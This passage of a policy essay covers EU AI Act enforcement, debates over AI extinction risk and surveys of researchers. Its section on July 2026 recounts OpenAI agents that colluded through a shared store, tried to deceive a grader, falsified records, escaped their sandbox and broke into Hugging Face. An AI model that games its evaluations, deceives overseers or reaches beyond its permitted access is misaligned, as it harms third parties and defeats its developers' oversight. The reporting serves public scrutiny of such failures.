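The first draft called for independent experts to test a model before release, but left much of the detail open. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, argued that EU legislators had deliberately kept compulsory external assessment out of the Act. The Act's preamble gives this some support, because the phrase "internal or independent external testing" treats the two as alternatives. Safety researchers and non-profits pressed for compulsory external testing.

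In March 2025 the chairs kept the requirement for outside assessment but exempted models that could be deemed sufficiently safe. That draft called for outsiders to assess the systemic risk as a whole, while the final Code requires them only to evaluate the model. An outside tester might measure how much a model helps hackers, but the company then decides whether that level of help is acceptable.

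The final Code also lets a developer go without external evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 working days. A developer must justify using either exemption to the AI Office. These exemptions moved the text closer to the trade associations' position, but the chairs did not attribute their changes to particular participants, so nobody can show that the associations won them.

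The rules do more for outside researchers once a model is on the market. Signatories must normally give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and they may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith. California's working group proposed similar protection that summer, but the state's legislators left it out of SB 53.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described external testing of very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act itself. That is roughly right for companies that signed the safety chapter. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them. Elon Musk's company signed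 only that chapter, and Meta signed nothing. The Commission might struggle to make Meta hire outside testers, given the wording of the preamble.

### Complaints from campaigners and companies

The AI Office held separate workshops where developers met the chairs. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave the companies privileged access. Other participants mostly had to submit questions through an online tool and compete for votes to get an answer. The AI Office had a practical reason to hold the workshops, because developers would have to carry out the measures and knew which ones were feasible. But the chairs could have published detailed minutes so that everyone else could challenge what the companies said.

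Campaigners also objected to the choice of risks. The March draft required every developer of a systemic-risk model to assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It moved large-scale discrimination to a second list that developers only had to consider. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe protested that fundamental rights had become optional, and Reporters Without Borders left the process.

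Companies, by contrast, complained that the Code was too strict. When Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

The chairs responded to both sides mainly by revising the text. The final Code keeps the four compulsory risks but also requires developers to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. The Act's definition of systemic risk supports keeping the compulsory list short, because it covers only risks specific to the most capable models, and small models can discriminate too. However, developers largely decide for themselves whether another risk is serious enough to count.

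### Sixty experts for enforcement

To support enforcement, the Act created a scientific panel that advises the AI Office and national authorities. In June 2025, the Commission invited applications from people with a PhD or equivalent experience (European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025)). On 1 June 2026, two months before its enforcement powers began, the Commission appointed 60 experts for renewable two-year terms (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)).

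The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four fifths of the members to be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these countries should have between one and three members if it has suitable applicants. On the Commission's published list, 49 of the 60 members meet the nationality condition, one more than the minimum. The other 11 include two Americans, two Canadians, two Britons and a Chinese national. Every EU country has at least one member, but Liechtenstein has none.

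The quota is based on nationality, not place of work. Of the three Italians, only Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome works in Italy, according to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI*. The other two are at Oxford and Cambridge.

The Commission says most members work in academia but gives no exact number. The rest come from independent research, civil society and organisations linked to the public sector. The independent researchers include Marius Hobbhahn, co-founder of Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, co-founder of FAR.AI. Both organisations test AI models for dangerous behaviour. Other members, including Anderljung of GovAI and the panel's vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, have backgrounds in policy non-profits. Moës has led The Future Society.

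Some institutions are heavily represented on the panel. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and two other members belong to the same Cambridge research centre, and two more used to, according to the University of Cambridge. Four of the Code's 13 authors (Anderljung, Bengio, Castets-Renard and Samwald) are also on the panel. These four know what each measure in the Code was meant to achieve, but they may be slower than a newcomer to conclude that a measure doesn't work. The overlap extends beyond the EU, since Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel.

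Companies are represented in the Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed on the same day. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) counts 174 members from academia, civil society and industry. The EU keeps company representatives separate from its independent experts, whereas Trump's science council appoints executives as experts.

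### The test of independence

Panel members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their two-year term. The rule does not exclude former employees, such as Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI. It applies to the expert personally, so a professor whose laboratory receives company grants can still qualify, as can a researcher whose employer tests models for developers.

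The declaration of interests covers such ties. The form is annexed to the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025). It asks about:

- jobs, consulting and unpaid posts in the past five years
- support that the expert or their research organisation received in the same period
- shares worth more than €10,000 in any one company, or carrying at least 5% of the votes
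- patents and other intellectual property
- the interests of partners, parents and children

This is much more than a professor has to disclose before testifying to the US House of Representatives. Candidates even have to state on the form whether they have held a position in which they "defended an opinion" on the subject, which covers at least some prior commitments to a cause. But a scientist who has publicly warned about AI for years without holding such a position could still answer no.

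Commission officials decide whether a candidate's declared interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can reject the candidate or keep them out of particular discussions and votes. The Commission must publish the declarations of everyone it appoints, so outsiders can question its decisions.

The test deals much less with independence from the Commission. Members may not take instructions from anyone, but the Commission appoints them, supplies the secretariat and assigns most of their work. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that one member, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, has also become Lead Scientific Adviser. The panel pays members only for tasks the AI Office requests, so those who prepare a warning on their own initiative apparently receive no pay for it.

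### How a qualified alert works

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning about a particular model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains what can trigger one, and the regulation of March 2025 sets out the procedure.

1. Members have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Alternatively, they suspect that it meets the Act's conditions for a systemic-risk model. The Act presumes this for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.
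2. They write down the facts and their reasons and identify the developer. They don't need an invitation from the AI Office.
3. A simple majority of the panel votes for the alert. With 60 members, that takes 31 votes.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only when the panel has supplied it.
5. If the AI Office decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit. Three panel members then advise the Commission on the measures. If it decides against action, it closes the alert.

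An alert can lead the Commission to demand documents or evaluate the model itself. The Commission can also require better safeguards, restrict the model's availability on the EU market, or withdraw it. If the Commission had not yet classified the model as a systemic risk, its developer may have to take on the extra duties. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), thinks an order to stop using a system until its provider proves compliance could hurt more than a fine.

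Thirty-one scientists on the panel can force the AI Office to decide within two weeks how to respond to an alert, but they cannot force it to investigate. The regulation requires the office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for information, but not when it closes an alert. Publishing the reasons for closing alerts would make it harder for the Commission to drop a warning because of pressure from a company or the US government.

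### What the panel can see

The panel has no direct access to AI models or to companies' internal documents. If the member in charge of a task needs information from a developer, at least a third of the panel (20 members) must authorise the request. The AI Office then considers whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must take trade secrets into account. If it agrees, the Commission asks the developer for the information.

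Only the member in charge and up to two colleagues may read what the developer sends, and only for a limited time. The other 57 members might therefore have to vote on an alert without seeing the documents behind it. Secrecy makes developers more willing to share sensitive material, but it weakens a large panel's main advantage, that many specialists can check the same evidence.

Examining a model itself requires a separate procedure. The Commission can evaluate the model and appoint panel members to do the work, with access through a software interface or even to the source code. An expert appointed this way could not publish the confidential parts of that work.

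### The first months of enforcement

The Commission had announced no qualified alert by late November 2026. The regulation does not list alerts among the documents the secretariat must publish, so an unannounced one is possible but seems unlikely. The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, and its members were still deciding what their initial work should cover, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

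The panel had already influenced enforcement less formally. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, and its members then contributed questions to further requests, which the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in early November. The questions covered every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU had been affected, and what the companies had changed since.

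The Commission needed the answers because its own information was incomplete. According to ECO, Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies don't always know what their agents are doing. If so, even a developer that cooperates fully cannot give the panel all the information it needs.

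It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because the agents escaped from test environments, a problem that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, though not tests in real-world conditions, so specialists doubt that it applies, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they start to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could act only after an escape, and an alert from the panel about a dangerous model still being tested would be of little use.

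Stuart Russell and several non-profits, including The Future Society, raised another weakness in a letter to EU leaders that autumn. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They want the EU to be able to verify claims about, for instance, test results and computing power, and to follow up its information requests with evaluations, fines or removal from the market where necessary. Many panel members could do this checking, but only the Commission can give them the access they would need.

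## Objections to the warnings from within machine learning

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers who sign its safety chapter to assess the risk of losing control of their models. Some leading AI researchers consider that danger imaginary, or much less urgent than other dangers. Yann LeCun expects engineers to build machines that obey, Melanie Mitchell thinks the warnings go beyond the evidence, and others object to the warnings' political effects. Most of these objections date from before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the incident partly tests them.

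### LeCun's engineering argument

LeCun explained his view in June 2023, in an interview that The Hub, a Canadian news site, recorded before a debate in Toronto. He argued that nobody could yet make human-level AI safe, just as nobody could have made a turbojet safe in 1930, before engineers had built one. He expected researchers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) where they could switch them off, and make them smarter step by step. He said that if they could not make such a system safe, they would not build it. As a precedent, he cited the nuclear-powered cars and rockets that people planned in the 1950s and then abandoned as too dangerous.

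He also doubted that an intelligent machine would seek power. People and baboons try to dominate one another because they evolved in hierarchical groups, but orangutans do not, and the smartest people are not usually the ones who want to lead. If the desire for power comes from evolution rather than intelligence, designers can leave it out.

LeCun called the language models of 2023 "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that they would disappear within five years, once researchers had replaced them with more controllable systems that could reason and plan. He had a design for such a system in mind, but nobody had built it.

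Bengio answered that a machine does not have to want power for its own sake to resist being switched off or to seek control of its surroundings, because both help with almost any goal. Max Tegmark, who debated on Bengio's side, doubted that developers would be as careful as LeCun assumed. Under commercial pressure, companies had already connected their models to the internet and taught them to write code, both of which many thinkers had advised against for years.

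Later events have weakened parts of LeCun's argument. In 2023 he said it was hard to get a top AI system to run for an hour without crashing, but by July 2026 many of OpenAI's agents were running for days. He also bet that language models would disappear by June 2028. They have not so far, although the newer ones do reason at length before answering. His plan relied on a sandbox, and OpenAI's sandbox failed that July.

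### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a test called ExploitGym, which OpenAI began running on 7 July with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved that way.

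OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but some of those with impossible tasks found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. Greenblatt (2026) reports that within about four hours they had a method of cheating that worked for every task. They had inferred from a published paper that a grader would read the records of their work and reject any answer obtained the wrong way, so they spent days trying to deceive it. OpenAI used no such grader, and the agents could have had a perfect score by simply submitting the codes.

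The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. About 700 agents took part, mainly to find clues about how the grading worked. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was outside the task and unethical, but they joined because it would help the group's project. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined. All the falsified entries found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling an automated grader rather than people. The attack faded on 12 July, when something outside the agents' control, probably an OpenAI process, stopped many of them at once. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

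OpenAI admitted much of this. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that its models, running with reduced safeguards, had acted in ways "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, and that the behaviour had first appeared in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several warnings that its models were getting out of their test environments.

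### What the incident shows about control

LeCun was unmoved. He blamed poorly isolated test environments and said the agents did what they were designed to do, according to *Está delirando*, a report by Argentina's El Destape on his October 2026 interview with *Fortune*. The evidence supports the first claim. The second is harder to accept, because the instructions allowed only one way of solving each task and the agents noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the rules. LeCun could still be right in a looser sense if training that rewarded passing tests taught the models to pass them by any means.

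Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, gave a more careful version of his argument in reply to Bengio, who had called the incident a wake-up call. According to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, she thinks calling an agent reckless is a category error. In her view, a product has no purposes apart from the specification, incentives and tests its developers chose, so deceptive behaviour is evidence of the company's failings. She wants compulsory testing, incident reports and liability for foreseeable harm.

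Dignum is right about who should answer for the attack, but her argument does not refute Bengio's. He assumes that people will specify goals badly and contain systems carelessly, especially when they are competing. If hundreds of agents ignored their instructions because a company trained and contained them badly, both accounts are true.

The incident supports part of Bengio's explanation of the danger. The agents sought wider access to computers as a step towards passing a test, although nobody had given them that goal. But some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chances of success so that others would learn something, which does not look like self-preservation. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 other cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

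None of this establishes that AI could cause human extinction. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues left out the most relevant questions: whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators could not run the main model involved. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although it had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

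### Melanie Mitchell and the Munk Debate

Mitchell's objection concerns standards of evidence. In her interview with The Hub, she cited a *New York Times* report that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots) and lied to him. She looked into it and found that the model could not use the web, and that a person had guided it at every step, suggested the hiring website and typed everything in. She argued that people are prone to believe such stories because they readily see intentions in anything that uses language, and that AI researchers are prone to believe them because they like to think their work will change the world.

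She accepted that AI could worsen disinformation and bias, and thought that a much greater disaster could plausibly come only from malicious people using it. Even then, she expected society to cope, because its institutions and technologies provide layers of protection. She thought extinction scenarios went far beyond anything researchers had observed and that spreading them could do harm.

Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun debated Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark in Toronto on 22 June 2023 on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The event was part of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate.

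| Vote | For the motion | Against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| After the debate | 64% | 36% |

Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) declares Mitchell and LeCun the winners because opinion moved three points their way, but the shift may mean nothing. According to von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), the voting system broke down at the end and the organisers collected the second vote by email, so nobody outside Munk Debates knows how many people replied. Von Wendt openly sides with Bengio and Tegmark, but the breakdown would weaken any conclusion from the vote, including one in their favour. Munk Debates (2023) also reported that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. The votes do not show this, because people who switched in opposite directions would cancel out.

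*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people before and after a Harvard event in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that predicts extinction. Afterwards, their median estimate was a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continues unimpeded. Because audiences at such events choose to attend, this estimate is better evidence of who goes to them than of how large the risk is.

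The arguments are more informative than the votes. According to von Wendt, LeCun accepted that people could build superhuman AI and that it would be dangerous if built badly, while Mitchell did not expect superhuman AI in the foreseeable future. She also argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant and not misread their goals. But a system can understand an instruction and still not follow it. In a small example from July 2026, the agents restated the rules in their reasoning and then broke them.

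Part of Mitchell's demand for tests has therefore become easier to meet. Researchers can now count how often agents disobey and how many join in, and identify what stops them. They still cannot test whether a far more capable system would do the same with fatal results. Bengio conceded in 2023 that he did not know when such systems would arrive, but said he would worry even if they were 20 years away, given how slowly governments had acted on climate change. His argument supports preparing under uncertainty but doesn't supply the evidence Mitchell asked for.

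### Why extinction probabilities have no firm basis

Hinton said in December 2024 that there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. Earlier that year, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had examined the possible ways of arriving at such a number and argued that nobody can justify one well enough for a government to act on it.

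The usual way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. A car insurer estimates a driver's chance of crashing from how often similar drivers in the same city have crashed. Those drivers are the reference class. To support a figure of 10 to 20% this way, Hinton would need something like a record of many civilisations that had built machines smarter than themselves, of which between a tenth and a fifth had died out. Forecasters have tried substitutes such as extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass casualties, but none of these is evidence about whether people can keep control of a superhuman machine. Counting deaths that AI has already caused would not help either. In the blog post *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that such a count would probably give a very low figure, but for today's AI and not for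 the future systems people fear.

Scientists can sometimes estimate a risk without past cases if they have a reliable theory, but no such theory connects computing power to loss of control over AI. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth because they know how often small ones do and how the frequency falls with size.

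That leaves personal judgement, on which experts differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events, to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another.

| Group | Lower quarter at or below | Median | Upper quarter at or above |
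| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Almost 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor show why comparing track records is not a reliable way to decide whose forecasts of rare events to trust. One forecaster might always give the true probability, while another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. On a standard scoring rule, the gap between their average scores is of the order of 0.01², or 1 in 10,000. Luck also affects the averages, and its effect shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so it would take around 100 million forecasts to be fairly sure which forecaster is better. Someone who greatly exaggerates tiny risks can therefore have an excellent record.

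Numbers also lose their meaning as people pass them on. Von Wendt first recorded Bengio as giving a 10 to 50% probability of an existential catastrophe. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figures were for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a research workshop. More estimates have followed. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10% (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). In November, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, was still complaining that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence (Mediafax, reporting interviews by *WIRED*).

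As a reader pointed out beneath Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, if the uncertainty is that great, it also undermines their own claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A government that declines to use numbers still has to judge the risk, because doing nothing also assumes that the risk is tolerable. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees with them that there is little empirical evidence but accepts that expert guesses may be the best available. He recommends describing uncertainty in ways other than a single probability.

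On balance, Hinton's figure of 15% is no basis for calculating how much safety is worth. Hinton says he gives numbers to convey seriousness, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not much object to that use. But the figure's lack of foundation is not evidence that the true risk is small.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in the April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects. But they expect these to take decades, because a new method has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around them, which took about 40 years. Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm, as in hospitals. They argue that society would therefore have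 time to notice problems and adapt, and that governments should focus on resilience rather than on limiting what models can do.

People who expect much faster change reply that AI might speed up the adaptation too, and that AI research itself faces fewer of these delays. A company can use a model in its own laboratory without waiting for customers, regulators or hospital managers. Hinton, Bengio and 20 co-authors make this their main concern in their 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion.

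In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who expect rapid progress. The two sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until far more capable systems existed, that such systems would not be normal if they arrived within a few years, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. This narrowed the dispute to whether such systems will arrive soon.

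The Hugging Face attack provides evidence for both sides. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released and did not plan to, so slow adoption could not have protected anyone. But Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents by ordinary means, such as cancelling the credentials they were using, which is the sort of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Employment figures are also ambiguous. Mediafax cites a Stanford finding that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 19% since 2022 in occupations exposed to AI. That decline is faster than one would expect from a technology like electricity, but it concerns one age group and may have other causes.

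### Present harms and the competition for attention

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after Google forced her out, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, object to the warnings' focus on powerful future AI. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), they and two co-authors argued that language models produce likely sequences of words without understanding them, repeat the prejudices in their training data and use a lot of energy. When the pause letter appeared in March 2023, the four replied that AI's harms were already present and came from companies' decisions. They listed worker exploitation, data taken without consent, synthetic media and the concentration of power. In their view, talk of powerful future minds made the companies seem less responsible for what their products did and made those products look more impressive.

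The usual reply is that a government can deal with both immediate harms and existential risk. Bengio's 2023 testimony to the Senate covered biased loan algorithms as well as rogue AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, reported experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation.

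That is good evidence about the public, but Gebru and Bender were at least as concerned about institutions, which have limited staff and budgets. The evidence about institutions is mixed. AISI, the International AI Safety Report and the EU's code have all given bias or discrimination less attention since 2025. But the US Congress and the British Parliament have passed laws against sexual deepfakes and have not required licences for frontier models.

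The line between present and future harms is also less clear than it was in 2023. AI agents have now broken into a real company's systems. Khlaaf's main worry in November 2026 was that operators of nuclear systems might rely on AI models too unreliable for the job, which could be catastrophic even without superhuman intelligence.

### Who benefits from fear

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in October 2023 that large technology companies were encouraging fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open models. Licences and audits cost such companies little but could stop a start-up, and liability could discourage open releases, as Li argued when opposing SB 1047. LeCun agrees, though he has a commercial interest in the question as a former Meta executive who now runs a start-up. In an autumn 2026 report by TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State,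 he called "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, arguing that AI will mediate everything people read and hear.

The argument is economically plausible, and the White House accord of September 2026 illustrates it, since six large companies will agree on safety standards among themselves. But large companies have often fought the rules the warnings inspired. Meta refused to sign the EU's code, and California's main business lobby opposed SB 1047. Mitchell noticed in 2023 that companies called for regulation but sometimes lobbied against it. Legislators can also design rules that spare small firms, as California did in SB 53.

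Open models are a harder case. Some supporters of regulation, including Bengio, have accepted fewer open releases in exchange for safety, so the loss Ng and LeCun describe is real. Whether the trade-off is justified depends on how dangerous the models are, and the motives of the companies that warn about them are not evidence either way.

### Which critics have changed their minds

In June 2023, Yann LeCun called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). On 1 October 2026, eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Anthropic's Dario Amodei "deluded" (Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

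Kapoor has changed his emphasis more than his position. By November 2026 he thought AI might give cyber attackers an advantage over defenders for the next few years, according to Mediafax. He called it a temporary advantage that exists because defenders need time to adapt, which is what one would expect if AI is a normal technology.

The people giving the warnings have not softened either. On 24 November 2026, a CBS News headline quoted the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio as saying "We're racing towards huge dangers." His large change of view came earlier, in 2023, when he said that recent progress had persuaded him, even though it came from more data and computing power rather than new science.

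### Facts, values and policy

Some of these disputes are about facts that people can eventually check. LeCun's prediction about language models expires in June 2028. If companies published how many agents they run as well as how many misbehave, researchers could work out whether more capable models disobey more often. METR's 44 cases can't show this without the total number of runs. Reliable rates would show whether LeCun's method of making systems smarter and safer step by step is working, though not how likely extinction is.

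Evidence will not settle how much weight to give people who do not exist yet. Anyone who counts all possible future generations can conclude that even a tiny risk of extinction outweighs every other concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Gebru and Bender give more weight to people whom companies are harming today. Someone could accept or reject that priority regardless of how likely they think extinction is.

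Researchers also disagree about what a government should do while the facts remain in doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a democratic state needs reasons it can explain before it limits people's freedom, so those who want restrictions must justify their estimates. Russell puts the burden on developers, who he says should show that a system is safe before selling it. A calculation illustrates why they disagree so sharply. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives, and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. Forecasters' estimates differ by at least that factor of 100, so a government can justify almost any policy by choosing which estimate to believe.

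Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend measures that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader who criticised their essay wanted measures to help if the risk is high, too. Incident reporting and independent testing meet both conditions reasonably well. Dignum wants compulsory testing and incident reports because companies should answer for their products, and Bengio wants outside audits because he fears losing control of AI. They can support much the same law without agreeing about extinction. A general limit on how capable models may become, however, is hard to justify if LeCun is right.

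## What surveys of AI researchers show

The AI researcher Yann LeCun says extinction does not worry him at all. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Survey teams have emailed tens of thousands of AI researchers to find out what less famous ones think. When asked for a probability of disaster, most give answers closer to Hinton's than to LeCun's, but hardly any name extinction as their main worry.

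### The four main surveys

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has run the longest series of these surveys, starting in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, which surveyed researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

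For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed far more people. They invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited.

The smallest of the four surveys was designed to find out why researchers disagree. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked researchers and graduate students how much they agreed with nine statements about AI risk.

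| Survey | Date | Responses analysed | Response rate | A main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Median chance of extinction or similar disaster 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| AI Impacts' next round | December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | Median 10% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June and July 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% | 3% worry most about existential risk |
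| Field | Published February 2025 | 111 | 10% | 43% think people overstate catastrophic risk |

All four predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but two small polls have followed it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October and 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80%, others thought it was low, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to say. Neither poll is large enough to show whether the attack changed many minds.

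### How wording moves the answers

In 2023, AI Impacts gave each survey respondent one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The general question was how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version specified that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The third added a limit of 100 years, as IFLScience reported. All respondents also assigned probabilities, totaling 100%, to five possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad, of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

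| Outcome | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction or disempowerment through AI | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through loss of control | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from any AI cause within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 5% | 38% |

The loss-of-control answers are too high to be consistent with the others. Extinction through loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction through AI in general. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine, which is a familiar effect in psychology.

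The doubled median also overstates the effect. People like round numbers, so many answer 5% or 10% and few answer 7%. The median can therefore jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering at least 10% rises from just under half to just over half. The median for the general question doubled in the same way between rounds, from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, although the share giving at least 10% across all three versions rose only from about 47% to 51%.

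People leave out some of the wording when they quote the results. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, told TVW that the median researcher saw about a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". But a respondent who expects people to survive under permanent machine control could also have answered 10%.

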